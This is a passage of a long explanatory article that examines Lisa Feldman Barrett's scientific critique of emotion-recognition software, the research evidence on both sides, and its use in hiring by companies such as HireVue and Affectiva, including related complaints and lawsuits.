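# Lisa Feldman Barrett's critique of emotion-recognition products in hiring and surveillance

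## What the products claim and what Barrett says against them

Emotion recognition software, also called emotion AI or affect recognition, is designed to infer what a person feels from their face, voice, body or written words. Its buyers include employers, call centres and advertisers. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has argued in the press since 2014 that the companies selling it rely on a scientific mistake, because nobody can read a person's emotions from the face alone.

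Barrett's plainest example is a job interview, which she described in a May 2024 essay in The Wall Street Journal that Bownds (2024) reprinted in his blog post *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?* The interviewer asks a question that takes thought, and the candidate scowls in concentration. An AI model analyzing the camera feed labels the face angry, and the hiring team turns the candidate down for seeming to have a short temper. The software has not malfunctioned, since the candidate did scowl and it detected the scowl correctly.

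### From a face to a score

A typical face-based product first finds a face in the image and then codes its movements. Researchers who do this by eye use the Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978 by Paul Ekman and a colleague, which breaks visible movement into numbered action units. Lowering the brows is unit 4. Pulling the lip corners outwards and upwards, or smiling, is unit 12, as Rana el Kaliouby, co-founder of the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, explained in *Software that detects how you feel*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist? Human coders train for many weeks to do this consistently, and software now does it automatically. The system is purely descriptive, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in their research review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. A coder who writes down "4" records that the brows were lowered, but not why.

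The product then maps the movements to an emotion word. One published scheme treats units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together (brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips tightened) as anger, and units 6 and 12 as happiness. A company can build such a table into its product, or it can have people label thousands of faces with emotion words and train a model to predict the labels. A trained model may combine the coding and the mapping, and a buyer cannot tell from the output where description ended and interpretation began.

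Finally, the product turns the word into something a customer can use. Microsoft's Emotion API, as the company described it in 2018, returned a confidence figure for each of eight states, including anger, surprise and "neutral". The meeting software Headroom, which A/UK discusses in *When they say an AI machine can read your face*, showed the speaker a gauge of the audience's attention. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) recounts that an emotion-recognition program scored the Mona Lisa in 2005 as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Those figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the possibility that the sitter felt none of these emotions.

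Barrett objects to inferring emotions from facial movements. The same Northeastern article describes a system that doesn't need to do this. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors to open for anyone who smiled. Such a door only has to find a face and detect a smile, whether or not the person is happy. The interview software in Barrett's essay has to infer what the person feels, because the hiring team cares about temper.

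### The theories and the terms

Scarantino (2014) called Barrett one of the main champions of psychological constructionism in the introduction to an interview with her, *Why Emotions Are Situated Conceptualizations*. In her version, the theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each instance of an emotion from bodily signals, past experience and the situation, so two instances of anger may have little in common that a camera could record.

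Barrett and her co-authors use the term "common view" for the belief she opposes, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a telltale facial configuration. The scientific theory behind it, the basic-emotion view, is more qualified. Psychologists associate this theory above all with Ekman. It holds that some emotions have evolved, widely shared expressions that vary around a typical form. Supporters attribute larger departures to other influences, such as social rules about what to show or a deliberate effort to hide a feeling.

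Barrett and colleagues use several criteria to judge whether a scowl can stand for anger. Reliability is how often people scowl when they are angry. Specificity is the degree to which they scowl only when they are angry, and not also when they are sad, confused or have indigestion. Generalizability is whether those patterns hold across people, situations and cultures, so that a result from students in a laboratory also applies to nervous applicants in an office. Barrett and colleagues add validity, which requires independent evidence that the scowling person was in fact angry, and note that studies almost never address it.

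To infer anger from a scowl, a product needs p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. Reliability is p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls. Calculating the first from the second requires the base rate, meaning how common anger is among the people and moments observed. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that candidates are angry in 20 of 1,000 moments from job interviews and scowl in 10% of the other 980, mostly from concentration. According to Barrett's 2024 essay, people scowl about 35% of the time when they are angry, which would give 7 angry scowls. The other moments would give 98 more, so 7 of the 105 scowls would come from anger.

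So the scowl is informative, since it more than triples the chance of anger, from 2% to nearly 7%, but an alert that fired on every scowl would still be wrong 14 times out of 15. Barrett writes in the same essay that half of Westerners' scowls occur without anger. That share depends on how often people in a given setting are angry, which in most interviews is presumably seldom.

### The public case, 2014 to 2026

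Barrett made the argument to a general audience in *What Faces Can't Tell Us*, printed in The New York Times on 2 March 2014. She named Apple and the US Transportation Security Administration among the organisations relying on the idea that faces reveal emotions, but most of the piece concerned an experimental method. Since the 1960s, Ekman and others had shown people photographs of posed faces with a short list of emotion words, and most people matched the faces to the expected words. Barrett's laboratory suspected that people were getting hints from the list. When her team let people describe the faces freely, performance plummeted. Her researchers also showed the Himba people of Namibia 36 photographs of six actors each making six faces, and asked them to sort the pictures by how the actors felt. The Himba put the smiling faces in one pile and most of the wide-eyed faces in another, and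 mixed up the rest. They labelled their piles with words for actions, such as "laughing" and "looking".

Smagorinsky (2014) posted Barrett's op-ed, *What Faces Can't Tell Us*, in full to an academic mailing list the day it was published, and complained that it treated laboratory experiments as definitive about real social life. The Paul Ekman Group responded to the op-ed by saying that such a disagreement belonged in scientific journals, not the public press.

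In *Smile if you think robots can read our emotions*, published in the Financial Times, Barrett (2017) argued that Apple, Google, Facebook and other technology companies were together spending billions on a false belief. She also reported that Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time when given a word list, while Americans supply it less than half the time without one.

All of this evidence concerned how people judge faces. It bears only indirectly on the products, because disagreement among observers of a photograph does not reveal what the person in it felt. The 2019 review also covered studies of how people move their own faces during emotion, and Barrett drew on these in interviews that July. She told The Verge, in *AI 'EMOTION RECOGNITION' CAN'T BE TRUSTED*, that people scowl less than 30% of the time when angry, and said of the companies, "They can detect a scowl, but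 that's not the same thing as detecting anger." In a more conciliatory interview with The Washington Post, which the Daily Herald republished as *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20B industry*, she said that people make the expected face 20 to 30% of the time and otherwise move their faces in ways specific to the situation. She did not think the companies were trying to mislead anyone. In her view, they had the tools to study faces in context but were using them to ask the wrong questions.

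In February 2020 Barrett appeared at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Seattle with two of her co-authors, the psychologist Seth Pollak and the engineer Aleix Martinez. All three urged caution about claims that AI can interpret faces, according to the Waisman Center's *Facial-Recognition Technology Cannot Read Emotions, Scientists Say* (2020). Pollak said that people do not seem to need inborn knowledge of expressions, because human brains can work out the patterns from very little experience.

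Barrett widened her claim in the MIT Technology Review interview of the same year, which A/UK quotes at length. She said she knew of no technology that could read emotions in faces, "or voices or anything else". She also denied that facial movements show what people will do next, how honest they are or what they are good at in their jobs. That is a separate objection, and perhaps the more damaging one for hiring, because even an employer with a perfect anger detector would still have to show that a flash of anger in an interview predicts bad work. To illustrate the stakes, she asked whether parents would let an algorithm with 30% reliability decide their children's outcomes.

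In her 2022 Scientific American essay, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett blames the persistence of this mistake on essentialism, the assumption that all instances of anger share some hidden core and that departures from it are noise. She compares it to a dog show, where judges mark each animal against an ideal that no dog embodies. Darwin taught biologists to think of a species as a population of varied individuals, and Barrett wants emotions treated the same way, with variation as the norm. She writes that both camps accept that facial movements vary within an emotion, but disagree on whether enough uniformity remains to detect what someone feels. The essay raises the figure for scowling in anger to about 35%, which includes faces that make only some of the movements of a scowl, a qualification her shorter statements omit.

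The 2022 essay also applied the earlier complaint about word lists to machine learning. Barrett described a study of more than six million internet videos in which the people labelling faces for the AI could choose only emotion words such as "angry", not descriptions like "scowling". She returned to the study in The Wall Street Journal in 2024, adding that the labellers were all English speakers from India and that nobody could check what the strangers in the videos felt. A model trained on such labels learns how one group of people talks about faces, and adding more videos does not change that. She had also asked two image generators, Midjourney and DALL-E, for an angry person, and two chatbots how to recognise one. She got back scowls, furrowed brows and clenched teeth.

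By 2026 many products analysed more than faces. Ellen Cushing's feature in The Atlantic that May covered software for call-centre voices and chat transcripts as well as video. The Decoder's summary, *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, reports that a program called MorphCast analysed Cushing's meeting with her boss and labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested". In The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, Barrett said that movements of the face and body and tones of voice have no inherent emotional meaning. "They have relational meaning," she said. On 30 November 2026 Northeastern Global News reported her view of why machine learning had failed to settle a century-old argument about how to classify emotions.

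### What she does not claim

Several of Barrett's articles have headlines that are blunter than the articles themselves. In the 2019 review, Barrett and her co-authors accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that facial movements matter for social communication. They also say that the review is not a verdict on Ekman's theory.

Barrett also accepts that software can detect facial movements. In the MIT Technology Review interview, she said the best software does this really well under ideal laboratory conditions. It may do worse elsewhere. Alice Xiang of the Partnership on AI, whom A/UK also quotes, warned that systems trained largely on white faces can mistake smaller or hooded eyes for closed ones.

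Barrett does not rule out future machines that can read emotion. She wrote in the Financial Times that engineers could probably build a robot that learned one person's facial movements, in context, over a long time. She thought generalising across all people and cultures would be far harder, and pointed out that in some places a shake of the head means yes. She told Popular Science that technology might one day read a person's mood from the face, if it read the face in context.

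Barrett has stated her main point more broadly than her case against the products requires, writing in 2017 and again in 2024 that no universal expressions of emotion exist. If a scowl nearly always meant anger in Ohio, an employer there could rely on it even if it didn't mean anger anywhere else. The problem for the products is that a scowl is a weak sign of anger even among the Western populations that researchers have studied most.

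### Three questions for a buyer

The 2024 essay ends with three questions to ask anyone selling emotion recognition. Barrett does not say how good the answers must be, though her criteria suggest what a good answer would contain.

Barrett first asks whether the company trained its model to account for the variety of real emotional life. A large number of faces in the training set does not show that it did. A convincing vendor would show recordings of the same people in many situations, including times when they pouted, laughed or sat still in anger, and times when they scowled in concentration or at a bad joke. It would have evidence of what those people felt that did not rely on someone looking at their faces. It would also publish error rates for the buyer's intended setting, including how often the product labels a candidate angry when they are only thinking. Barrett and colleagues count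 reliability and specificity rates of 70 to 90% as strong support for the common view, and rates of 20 to 39% as weak support.

Barrett then asks whether the system separates observing a movement from inferring its meaning. A product that passed this test would report "brows lowered for three seconds" as a measurement and "possibly angry" as a guess, with separate evidence for each. She treats vocabulary as a warning sign and objects even to calling a movement a "facial expression". Microsoft's old product page would have failed because it described the emotions on its list as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

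Her last question is whether the model takes in abundant context, and she doesn't accept that also measuring voice and heart rate is enough. A human observer draws on all the senses and a lifetime of experience. In her own writing, the robot she described in 2017 comes closest to passing, since it studies one person for a long time. A hiring product observes a stranger for perhaps half an hour, so it could hardly pass however good its cameras were. An employer has a long history only with its existing staff, and collecting the data would mean watching them far more closely than current products do.

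## The evidence behind the critique and the scientists who dispute it

Most of the figures Barrett gives the press come from the 2019 review in Psychological Science in the Public Interest. The Association for Psychological Science brought together the five scientists who wrote it, and according to The Washington Post's *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20 billion industry*, they spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies. Not all of them initially shared Barrett's position. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, and Seth Pollak had both run experiments in which they treated posed scowls and gasps as the expressions of anger and fear. In the review, Barrett and her colleagues cite those experiments as examples of a flawed approach.

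### How often the expected face appears

The evidence that bears most directly on the products comes from studies that recorded people's faces while experimenters tried to evoke an emotion, often with a photograph or a short film clip. The psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled such studies in a meta-analysis, and the 2019 review relies on an expanded version covering 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the facial configuration expected for an emotion appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The mean correlation between the intensity of the facial configuration and the measure of emotion was .31, which means that emotion accounted for about a tenth of the variation in facial movement.

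Complete configurations were rarer. In the published version of the meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of .13 among studies that coded the whole face. Barrett (2022) appears to use the inverse of this result in *Context Reconsidered* when she writes that the full configurations were missing in 87% of almost 4,000 participants.

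All these numbers depend on knowing when a person is angry, and the experimenters mostly had to rely on participants' own reports. Barrett and colleagues accept that no measure of the body or brain reliably identifies anger. If a film meant to anger people merely bored some of them, their still faces are not evidence about anger, and the 22% is too low. A higher figure would not help vendors much, because they would still need to establish when people are angry to show that their products detect it.

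Supporters of the basic-emotion view attribute the low numbers to adults hiding or adjusting their expressions. Infants cannot do this deliberately, so the review covers studies of them at length. In one experiment, researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. Only 24% of the infants made the movements expected for anger, while 54% made those expected for surprise and 25% those expected for joy. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. Some of the infants may not have been angry or afraid, but social rules seem unlikely to explain these results.

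Adults come much closer to the expected faces when asked to pose. Students in countries including Gabon, India, Japan and the United States posed anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong agreement. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the expected faces are stereotypes, or widely shared beliefs about how faces show emotion. A product that does well on posed photographs may therefore have learned these stereotypes.

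The review is less conclusive about whether facial expressions are universal. It found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during real emotional events. Barrett's flat statement that no universal expressions exist therefore goes further than the evidence allows.

### Where the press figures come from

In July 2019 Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, that people scowl "approximately 25 per cent of the time" when angry. She gave The Verge a figure of under 30%, and gave The Washington Post a figure of 20 to 30% for expected facial expressions in general. All three figures fit the version of the meta-analysis that the review used.

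The later figure of 35%, from Barrett's Scientific American essay, includes partial scowls. In *Context Reconsidered*, she attributes it to the 2021 meta-analysis. The rise from 25% to 35% therefore reflects a revised pool of studies, not a discovery that angry people scowl more.

Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion (specificity). Her 2024 claim that half of scowls occur without anger must therefore come from another source, most likely a study of actors.

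### The actors' photographs

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, with Barrett as last-named author, used 604 photographs of 155 professional actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Nature Communications, 2021). The photographs came from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave the actors short scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

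Three trained coders recorded the action units in the faces. 839 online volunteers read the scenes without seeing the pictures and rated how much each evoked 13 emotions. The team used these ratings to sort the scenes into categories such as anger and fear. Another 842 people rated the faces alone, and 845 rated each face together with its scene.

The team compared each actor's face with the expected one by doubling the number of action units the two shared and dividing by the total number in both. An actor who showed only units 4 and 7, compared with an anger pattern of 4, 5, 7 and 23, would score 4/6, or .67. The typical score was below .4 for nine of the 13 emotions. It was somewhat higher for fear, happiness, surprise and awe, though awe had only two photographs. When the team analyzed only the most intense scenes, the faces were no closer to the expected patterns and were less specific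 to one emotion.

The scenes also influenced what people saw in the faces. Ratings of a face with its scene correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median correlation .84) than with ratings of the face alone (.66). Anger was the only emotion for which the scene did not outweigh the face. This is a slight difficulty for the critique, which relies heavily on the example of scowling.

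In the Northeastern University news article *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett said the actors worked from scenarios without emotion words. According to the paper, some scenarios did contain words such as "angry". If those words had any effect, they probably pushed the actors towards the stereotype, so the mistake does not weaken her conclusion. A more serious limitation is that the study used still photographs of people acting. Good actors may avoid an expression because it is obvious, and nobody measured what they felt.

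Le Mau and colleagues report that the actors scowled in about 30% of anger poses, and that half of all scowls were in scenes about something else. Both figures match Barrett's claim, but the second depends on how many anger scenes Schatz wrote. Anger was the largest category, with 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21%, so actors scowled in about 38 anger scenes. The same number of scowls in the other 476 scenes would mean that actors scowled in roughly 8% of those.

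### What a weak link means for one candidate

If anger were twice as common in the earlier interview example, candidates would be angry in 40 of 1,000 recorded answers. That number is still invented, and real interviews may contain less anger. Candidates would still scowl in 35% of the angry answers and 10% of the others. The 10% is a guess, close to the 8% implied by the actors' photographs. The software would detect scowls without error.

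Of the 110 resulting scowls, 14 (about 13%) express anger. The software also misses 26 angry answers because the candidates did not scowl.

The 10% matters a great deal, as the table shows. Everything else in the example stays the same.

| Scowls in answers without anger | Number of such scowls | Angry scowls | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 24 | 14 | 37% |
| 5% | 48 | 14 | 23% |
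| 10% | 96 | 14 | 13% |
| 20% | 192 | 14 | 7% |
| 35% | 336 | 14 | 4% |

In the last row, people scowl as often without anger as with it, so a scowl leaves the chance of anger at 4%. In every other row, a scowl raises that chance. But most scowls would mean anger only if candidates scowled in fewer than about 1.5% of the answers they gave when not angry, which seems implausibly low for people thinking hard in front of a camera.

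A sound scientific finding can therefore be useless to an interviewer. Psychologists usually test whether a link differs from zero, and a large sample makes even a tiny link detectable. In a single sample of 4,487 people, a correlation of .03 would pass the usual test. A weak signal can also help someone who compares averages over thousands of people, because many of the individual errors cancel out, but an employer deciding about one candidate can't average the errors away.

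### Coding a movement and inferring a feeling

Unlike the software in the example, real software missed some scowls when the review appeared. The automated systems that Barrett and colleagues surveyed agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions, with a well-lit face seen from the front. In a 2017 competition on images from less controlled conditions, accuracy fell below 83%.

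Even the 83% figure overstates how well the software performs. Most action units are absent from most faces, so a program that never reported a rare movement would be right nearly all the time. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of reported movements that are really there with the share of real movements that the program finds. It runs from 0 to 1 and was below .65 in the competition.

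Human coders are the standard here, but they also disagree with each other. In the actors study, their typical agreement was .71 on the same overlap measure. Le Mau and colleagues had wanted to use automated coding but abandoned it because their coders found that it systematically miscoded certain action units. The systems cited in that passage include Affectiva's software kit.

The competition is nearly a decade old, and newer vision models may well code faces better. That would not change the figure of 14 in 110, which is already based on a hypothetical perfect detector.

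Testing the second step, from movement to feeling, requires something to score the software against. One option is the person's own report of what they felt, which is imperfect but first-hand. The other is a label from someone who looked at the face. Labels are much cheaper to collect, but if the raters misjudged what people felt, a model trained on their labels can make the same mistakes and still score very well against similar raters. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that the developers of several automatic tools assumed that expressions match feelings, though researchers still dispute this.

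The same problem applies to multimodal models, which can take in speech and text along with the image. The actors study suggests that context would help them a lot, since the scene was the better guide to how people rated a face in its setting. But those ratings were other people's judgements. A model could label the biker "angry" from his scene alone, without using his face, and agree with most raters. To show that a model can read emotion, its makers would have to compare its answers with people's own reports of what they felt, and show that the face added something to the context.

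### The case for the other side

The oldest evidence for the basic-emotion view comes from the matching experiments with posed faces. A large 2002 meta-analysis, which Barrett discusses in *Context Reconsidered*, found that agreement fell only from 85% among Westerners to about 72% in cultures less like the United States. Ekman and others also found above-chance matching in remote societies. A short list of words cannot fully explain that result, because someone with no idea which face goes with "fear" should guess at random, however short the list.

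Barrett replies that people can learn the expected answers during the test. American children learned to match a made-up puffed-cheek face with the made-up word "pax" about as often as they matched the supposedly universal faces with their words. In another experiment, participants from the United States and China and Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania matched invented sounds to emotions for which they had no word. They too did better than chance, at rates similar to those in earlier studies of remote peoples. These experiments show that people can score well without an inborn code, but they do not establish that Ekman's participants learned the answers during the test.

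The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner have since built a stronger case, using methods that answer several of the old objections. They and their colleagues replaced a handful of exaggerated poses with thousands of more natural faces, voices and bodies. In one study, they let some participants type their own answers, with suggestions from a list of 600 emotion terms, and found no statistical difference between this group and participants who chose from 31 words. They also argue that there are many more than six emotions, with gradients between them, so evidence against six fixed facial expressions does not refute their view.

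In 2021 Cowen and colleagues reported in Nature that 16 kinds of facial expression occur in similar contexts around the world. Raters in India labelled 186,744 short clips, a neural network learned to predict their labels, and the team applied the network to more than six million videos. Barrett objected in her essays for the general public that the raters shared a background. She also objects that they could see the scene around each face, so their labels may partly describe the scene. The team also dropped a third of the emotion labels, some because the network predicted them poorly.

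Her objections do not refute the result. If the Indian raters' labels reflected only a local habit of speech, it would be surprising for the faces they picked out to appear at similar kinds of events in other parts of the world. The study is good evidence that people in many places use their faces in similar ways on similar occasions. It is much weaker evidence about what they feel, because people may smile at a wedding whether or not they are happy, and no one asked the people in the videos how they felt.

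Barrett prefers a study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, her co-author on the 2019 review. They searched the internet for emotion words in six languages and collected about seven million images of faces. Only 35 facial configurations appeared in all six languages, and none matched the expressions Darwin proposed. The study has the same weakness as the Nature study, because an image that a search engine returns for "angry" may show someone who was not angry.

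The most direct challenge uses the same data as Barrett. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower and colleagues reanalyse the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols and reach the opposite conclusion. They calculate that the link between emotion and expression is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology. They argue that the link would be even stronger if the meta-analysis had included studies that follow changes within the same person.

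Barrett answered that an effect can be large for psychology and still leave much room for error when someone judges an individual. Both sides are right about the arithmetic. Witkower and colleagues show that Durán and Fernández-Dols were wrong if they meant that no meaningful link exists. But comparing the link with other psychological effects doesn't help an employer, because most of those effects are also too weak to support decisions about one person. Studies within the same person could matter more for products. If someone's brow reliably drops as their anger rises, software trained on that person might learn to detect that anger, even if it could not judge a stranger.

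Barrett also sets a demanding threshold of 70% for strong evidence. It comes from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner about how often people choose the expected emotion for a face. She and her co-authors applied it to how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and Le Mau and colleagues also applied it to their overlap scores, which are not frequencies. A theory of emotion could be true with a rate of only 35% if people often suppress what they feel. The threshold makes more sense for a product, because its customers can judge emotion only from the visible face.

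Keltner does not defend the common view either. In a 2017 chapter that Barrett and colleagues quote, he and Daniel Cordaro wrote that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. The two sides still disagree about whether angry people's facial movements cluster around a typical pattern, as Keltner's side expects. Barrett and her co-authors want researchers to record the same individuals across many situations and times of day, which would let them look for such a pattern directly.

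## Job interviews, advertising and cars, and security screening

### HireVue's employability score

HireVue, a video-interview company in Utah, assessed job candidates from about half an hour of webcam footage. It began selling AI assessments in 2014 as an add-on to its interview software. Harwell (2019) reported in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, published in The Washington Post, that candidates answered half a dozen questions alone on camera and the software drew up to 500,000 data points from the recording. Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, said that facial action units could make up 29% of a candidate's score. Words and tone of voice made up the rest. More than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, were using the assessments, which had scored over a million people.

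To build a model for a job, HireVue had the employer's staff take the same test, from the weakest performers to the strongest. It then matched their answers to records of their work, such as how well they met sales quotas or how fast they resolved customer calls. The resulting "employability" score placed each new candidate in a high, medium or low tier. Employers could still hire from the bottom tier, but Hilton's head of recruitment said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the people the system ranked highly. Candidates did not see their scores.

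Barrett told Harwell she was "strongly skeptical" that HireVue's system could understand what it was looking at. She said a misread scowl, for example, could count against someone applying for a sales job. She was more guarded about the industry as a whole. In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, she said she did not know what every company was doing, but that the products she saw advertised routinely confused measuring a movement with inferring what it meant.

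Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, told Harwell that most AI researchers had "a limited understanding" of the psychology of workers. He said that human recruiters already reject people for their shoes or an untucked shirt, and that algorithms remove most of that. He added that HireVue had trained its algorithms on facial action units from people in many countries and cultures. The comparison with human recruiters is reasonable, since flawed algorithms can still be better than recruiters. But Larsen gave Harwell no figures to show that HireVue's were. A more diverse set of faces mainly helps software detect a scowl, which Barrett accepts it can do.

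A HireVue spokesperson was more conciliatory in March 2020, saying that the company agreed with Barrett's observations, according to The Sociable's *Emotion analytics used in AI recruitment tools*. The spokesperson also said that HireVue's assessments had never "read emotions" or tried to guess at candidates' inner states. That denial is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier descriptions. HireVue had told Harwell that its system examined candidates' perceived "enthusiasm", and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's case page, *In re HireVue*, quotes the company as listing "emotions" among the data it collected.

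### Predicting performance without naming an emotion

If the spokesperson was right and the model predicted job performance directly from facial movements, Barrett's objection to inferring anger from a scowl would no longer apply directly. If good salespeople raise their brows more often than bad ones, an employer can use that fact without knowing what any of them feel. The employer does need evidence that the facial data improve predictions for people who were not in the model's training data.

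There are still reasons to expect a poor result. A model that uses only the face cannot distinguish a scowl of concentration from a scowl of irritation. Existing staff may also move their faces differently from nervous applicants, so a pattern found among staff may not hold for applicants. Besides a forecast, HireVue gave employers a report card that rated traits such as "personal stability", meaning how well a candidate could cope with irritable customers or colleagues. Giving someone a low mark for stability partly because of how their face moved is very close to the inference Barrett criticises.

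In January 2021, HireVue announced in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessment models. The company had found that, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. Software for analysing language had also improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020, the same month as the spokesperson's statement.

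This result supports Barrett's practical advice more than her theory, because faces may carry some information about performance that a candidate's words already supply. But it also casts doubt on the old scores. If a candidate's face and words led to different predictions, the facial data could have moved that person into another tier while making the forecasts little better overall. The facial data may have helped more in 2014, when language analysis was weaker, but Zuloaga's announcement gives no figures for either period.

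With the same announcement, HireVue released an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing and quoted its conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. One writer who had seen the audit pointed out, in an article reposted by Low (2021), that it did not cover the facial-analysis assessments that had drawn the criticism.

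Besides HireVue, the companies in this business included Retorio, in Munich, which analysed faces, voices and words in 60-second answers and rated candidates on five personality traits. A manager at one client, Airtame, told Scientific American that the profiling worked, and shared a chart in which the performance of several recent sales hires tracked their scores. Several hires are far too few to show that the profiling worked, and the chart could not include the candidates Airtame rejected.

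### Complaints and lawsuits

On 6 November 2019, EPIC asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. It accused the company of deception for saying that it did not use facial recognition, a term the Commission also applies to software that analyses faces to predict expressions or emotions. HireVue's fuller denial, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, referred to tracking faces "for identity recognition purposes", so the dispute was partly about what the term meant. EPIC also made a charge closer to Barrett's, that the scoring was unfair because the algorithms were secret and HireVue had not shown that they could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence".

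When HireVue announced the withdrawal fourteen months later, it said the feature added little predictive power, but EPIC (2021) noted that the company had also acknowledged the public outcry. Both may have played a part, as may the federal complaint about the feature.

Later cases mostly concerned consent and lie detection. In Illinois, six applicants sued HireVue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of "face geometry", among other data. In its *Memorandum Order* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let most of their claims go forward. A former HireVue executive told the court that most customers did not use the AI assessments and that only one of the six plaintiffs had taken one, so a HireVue interview did not necessarily involve scoring the applicant's face.

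Three applicants dropped a proposed class action before the same judge in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). That August, Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) invited Illinois residents to claim about $150 each from a settlement covering interviews between January 2017 and June 2026. The settlement does not show whether the software worked, because the law concerns consent and even a perfectly accurate system can violate it.

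Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts, where employers may not give applicants lie detector tests. In his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker alleged that HireVue uploaded candidates' videos to Affectiva software that tracked anger, fear, joy and contempt. He also quoted HireVue's marketing claim that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection". If Baker was right about the Affectiva software, HireVue's statement that it had never read emotions was misleading at best. But this was still only an allegation when CVS reached a tentative settlement in July 2024, which HR Dive reported. Baker's interview took place in about January 2021, some ten months after HireVue says it stopped using facial analysis.

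A March 2025 complaint that is sometimes grouped with these cases concerns speech recognition and captioning. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) explains that the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners acted for a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion. They objected to automatic speech recognition, which often mistranscribes deaf speakers, and to Intuit's alleged refusal to provide human captioning. They did not allege that software had misread her face. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment, and Intuit also denied the allegations.

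HireVue told The Boston Globe (2023) that by May 2023 it had also dropped audio analysis and was scoring only transcripts of candidates' answers. The company, now styled Hirevue, launched a voice-based AI Interviewer in June 2026 (Hirevue, 2026). Barrett's critique largely does not apply to software that scores the content of an answer, but it would apply to a product that used tone of voice to judge what a candidate felt.

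### Affectiva and the argument from several signals

In 2019, Barrett and her co-authors named Affectiva, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab, among the companies claiming to read emotion. Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt*, a Nature feature from February 2020, reports that Affectiva had trained its software on more than 7 million faces from 87 countries and put its accuracy "in the 90th percentile". A percentile is a rank and does not measure how often the software is wrong. The company declined to comment on the underlying science.

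The meaning of "accurate" also depends on the labels. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* describes how Affectiva used trained coders to mark whether disgust was present in images. Such labels record how a face looked to the coders, not what the person felt.

Rana el Kaliouby, then Affectiva's chief executive, interviewed Barrett about the 2019 review on the company's podcast. Affectiva introduced the episode as a discussion of how hard it is to infer emotion from facial movements, and of the company's own lead in "mapping contextual variability with multiple signals". On this view, facial movements are ambiguous, but software can resolve the ambiguity by combining them with other evidence.

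This has some merit. In the earlier interview example, angry candidates were 3.5 times as likely to scowl as other candidates, and a scowl raised the chance of anger from 4% to 13%. If a raised voice is also 3.5 times as likely when a candidate is angry, and the two signals are independent among angry candidates and among the rest, a candidate who shows both has a 34% chance of being angry. Adding a racing heart, under the same assumptions, would raise that to 64%.

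The 64% figure assumes that the three signals are independent, but a candidate who is excited by a hard question may frown, speak louder and have a racing heart all at once. The signals then carry largely the same information, and the true chance of anger is well below 64%. This is a good reason to accept Barrett's later view that adding voice and heart rate does not supply enough context, and knowing that the question was hard would help more.

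Affectiva made a better argument in a later blog post, *Face Value*. It said that most of its work identified more than 20 facial movements, such as smiles and brow raises, and not the six emotions that Barrett "take[s] issue with". It accepted that a smile can mean happiness or embarrassment. But its analysts know which advert a viewer is watching and whether the scene is meant to be funny, and they can often check the viewer's survey answers too. This information is much closer to the context Barrett asks for than data from another sensor would be. However, the argument applies to a person using software to study an advert, not to an employer with an automatic score for a stranger.

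### Why advertising is an easier problem

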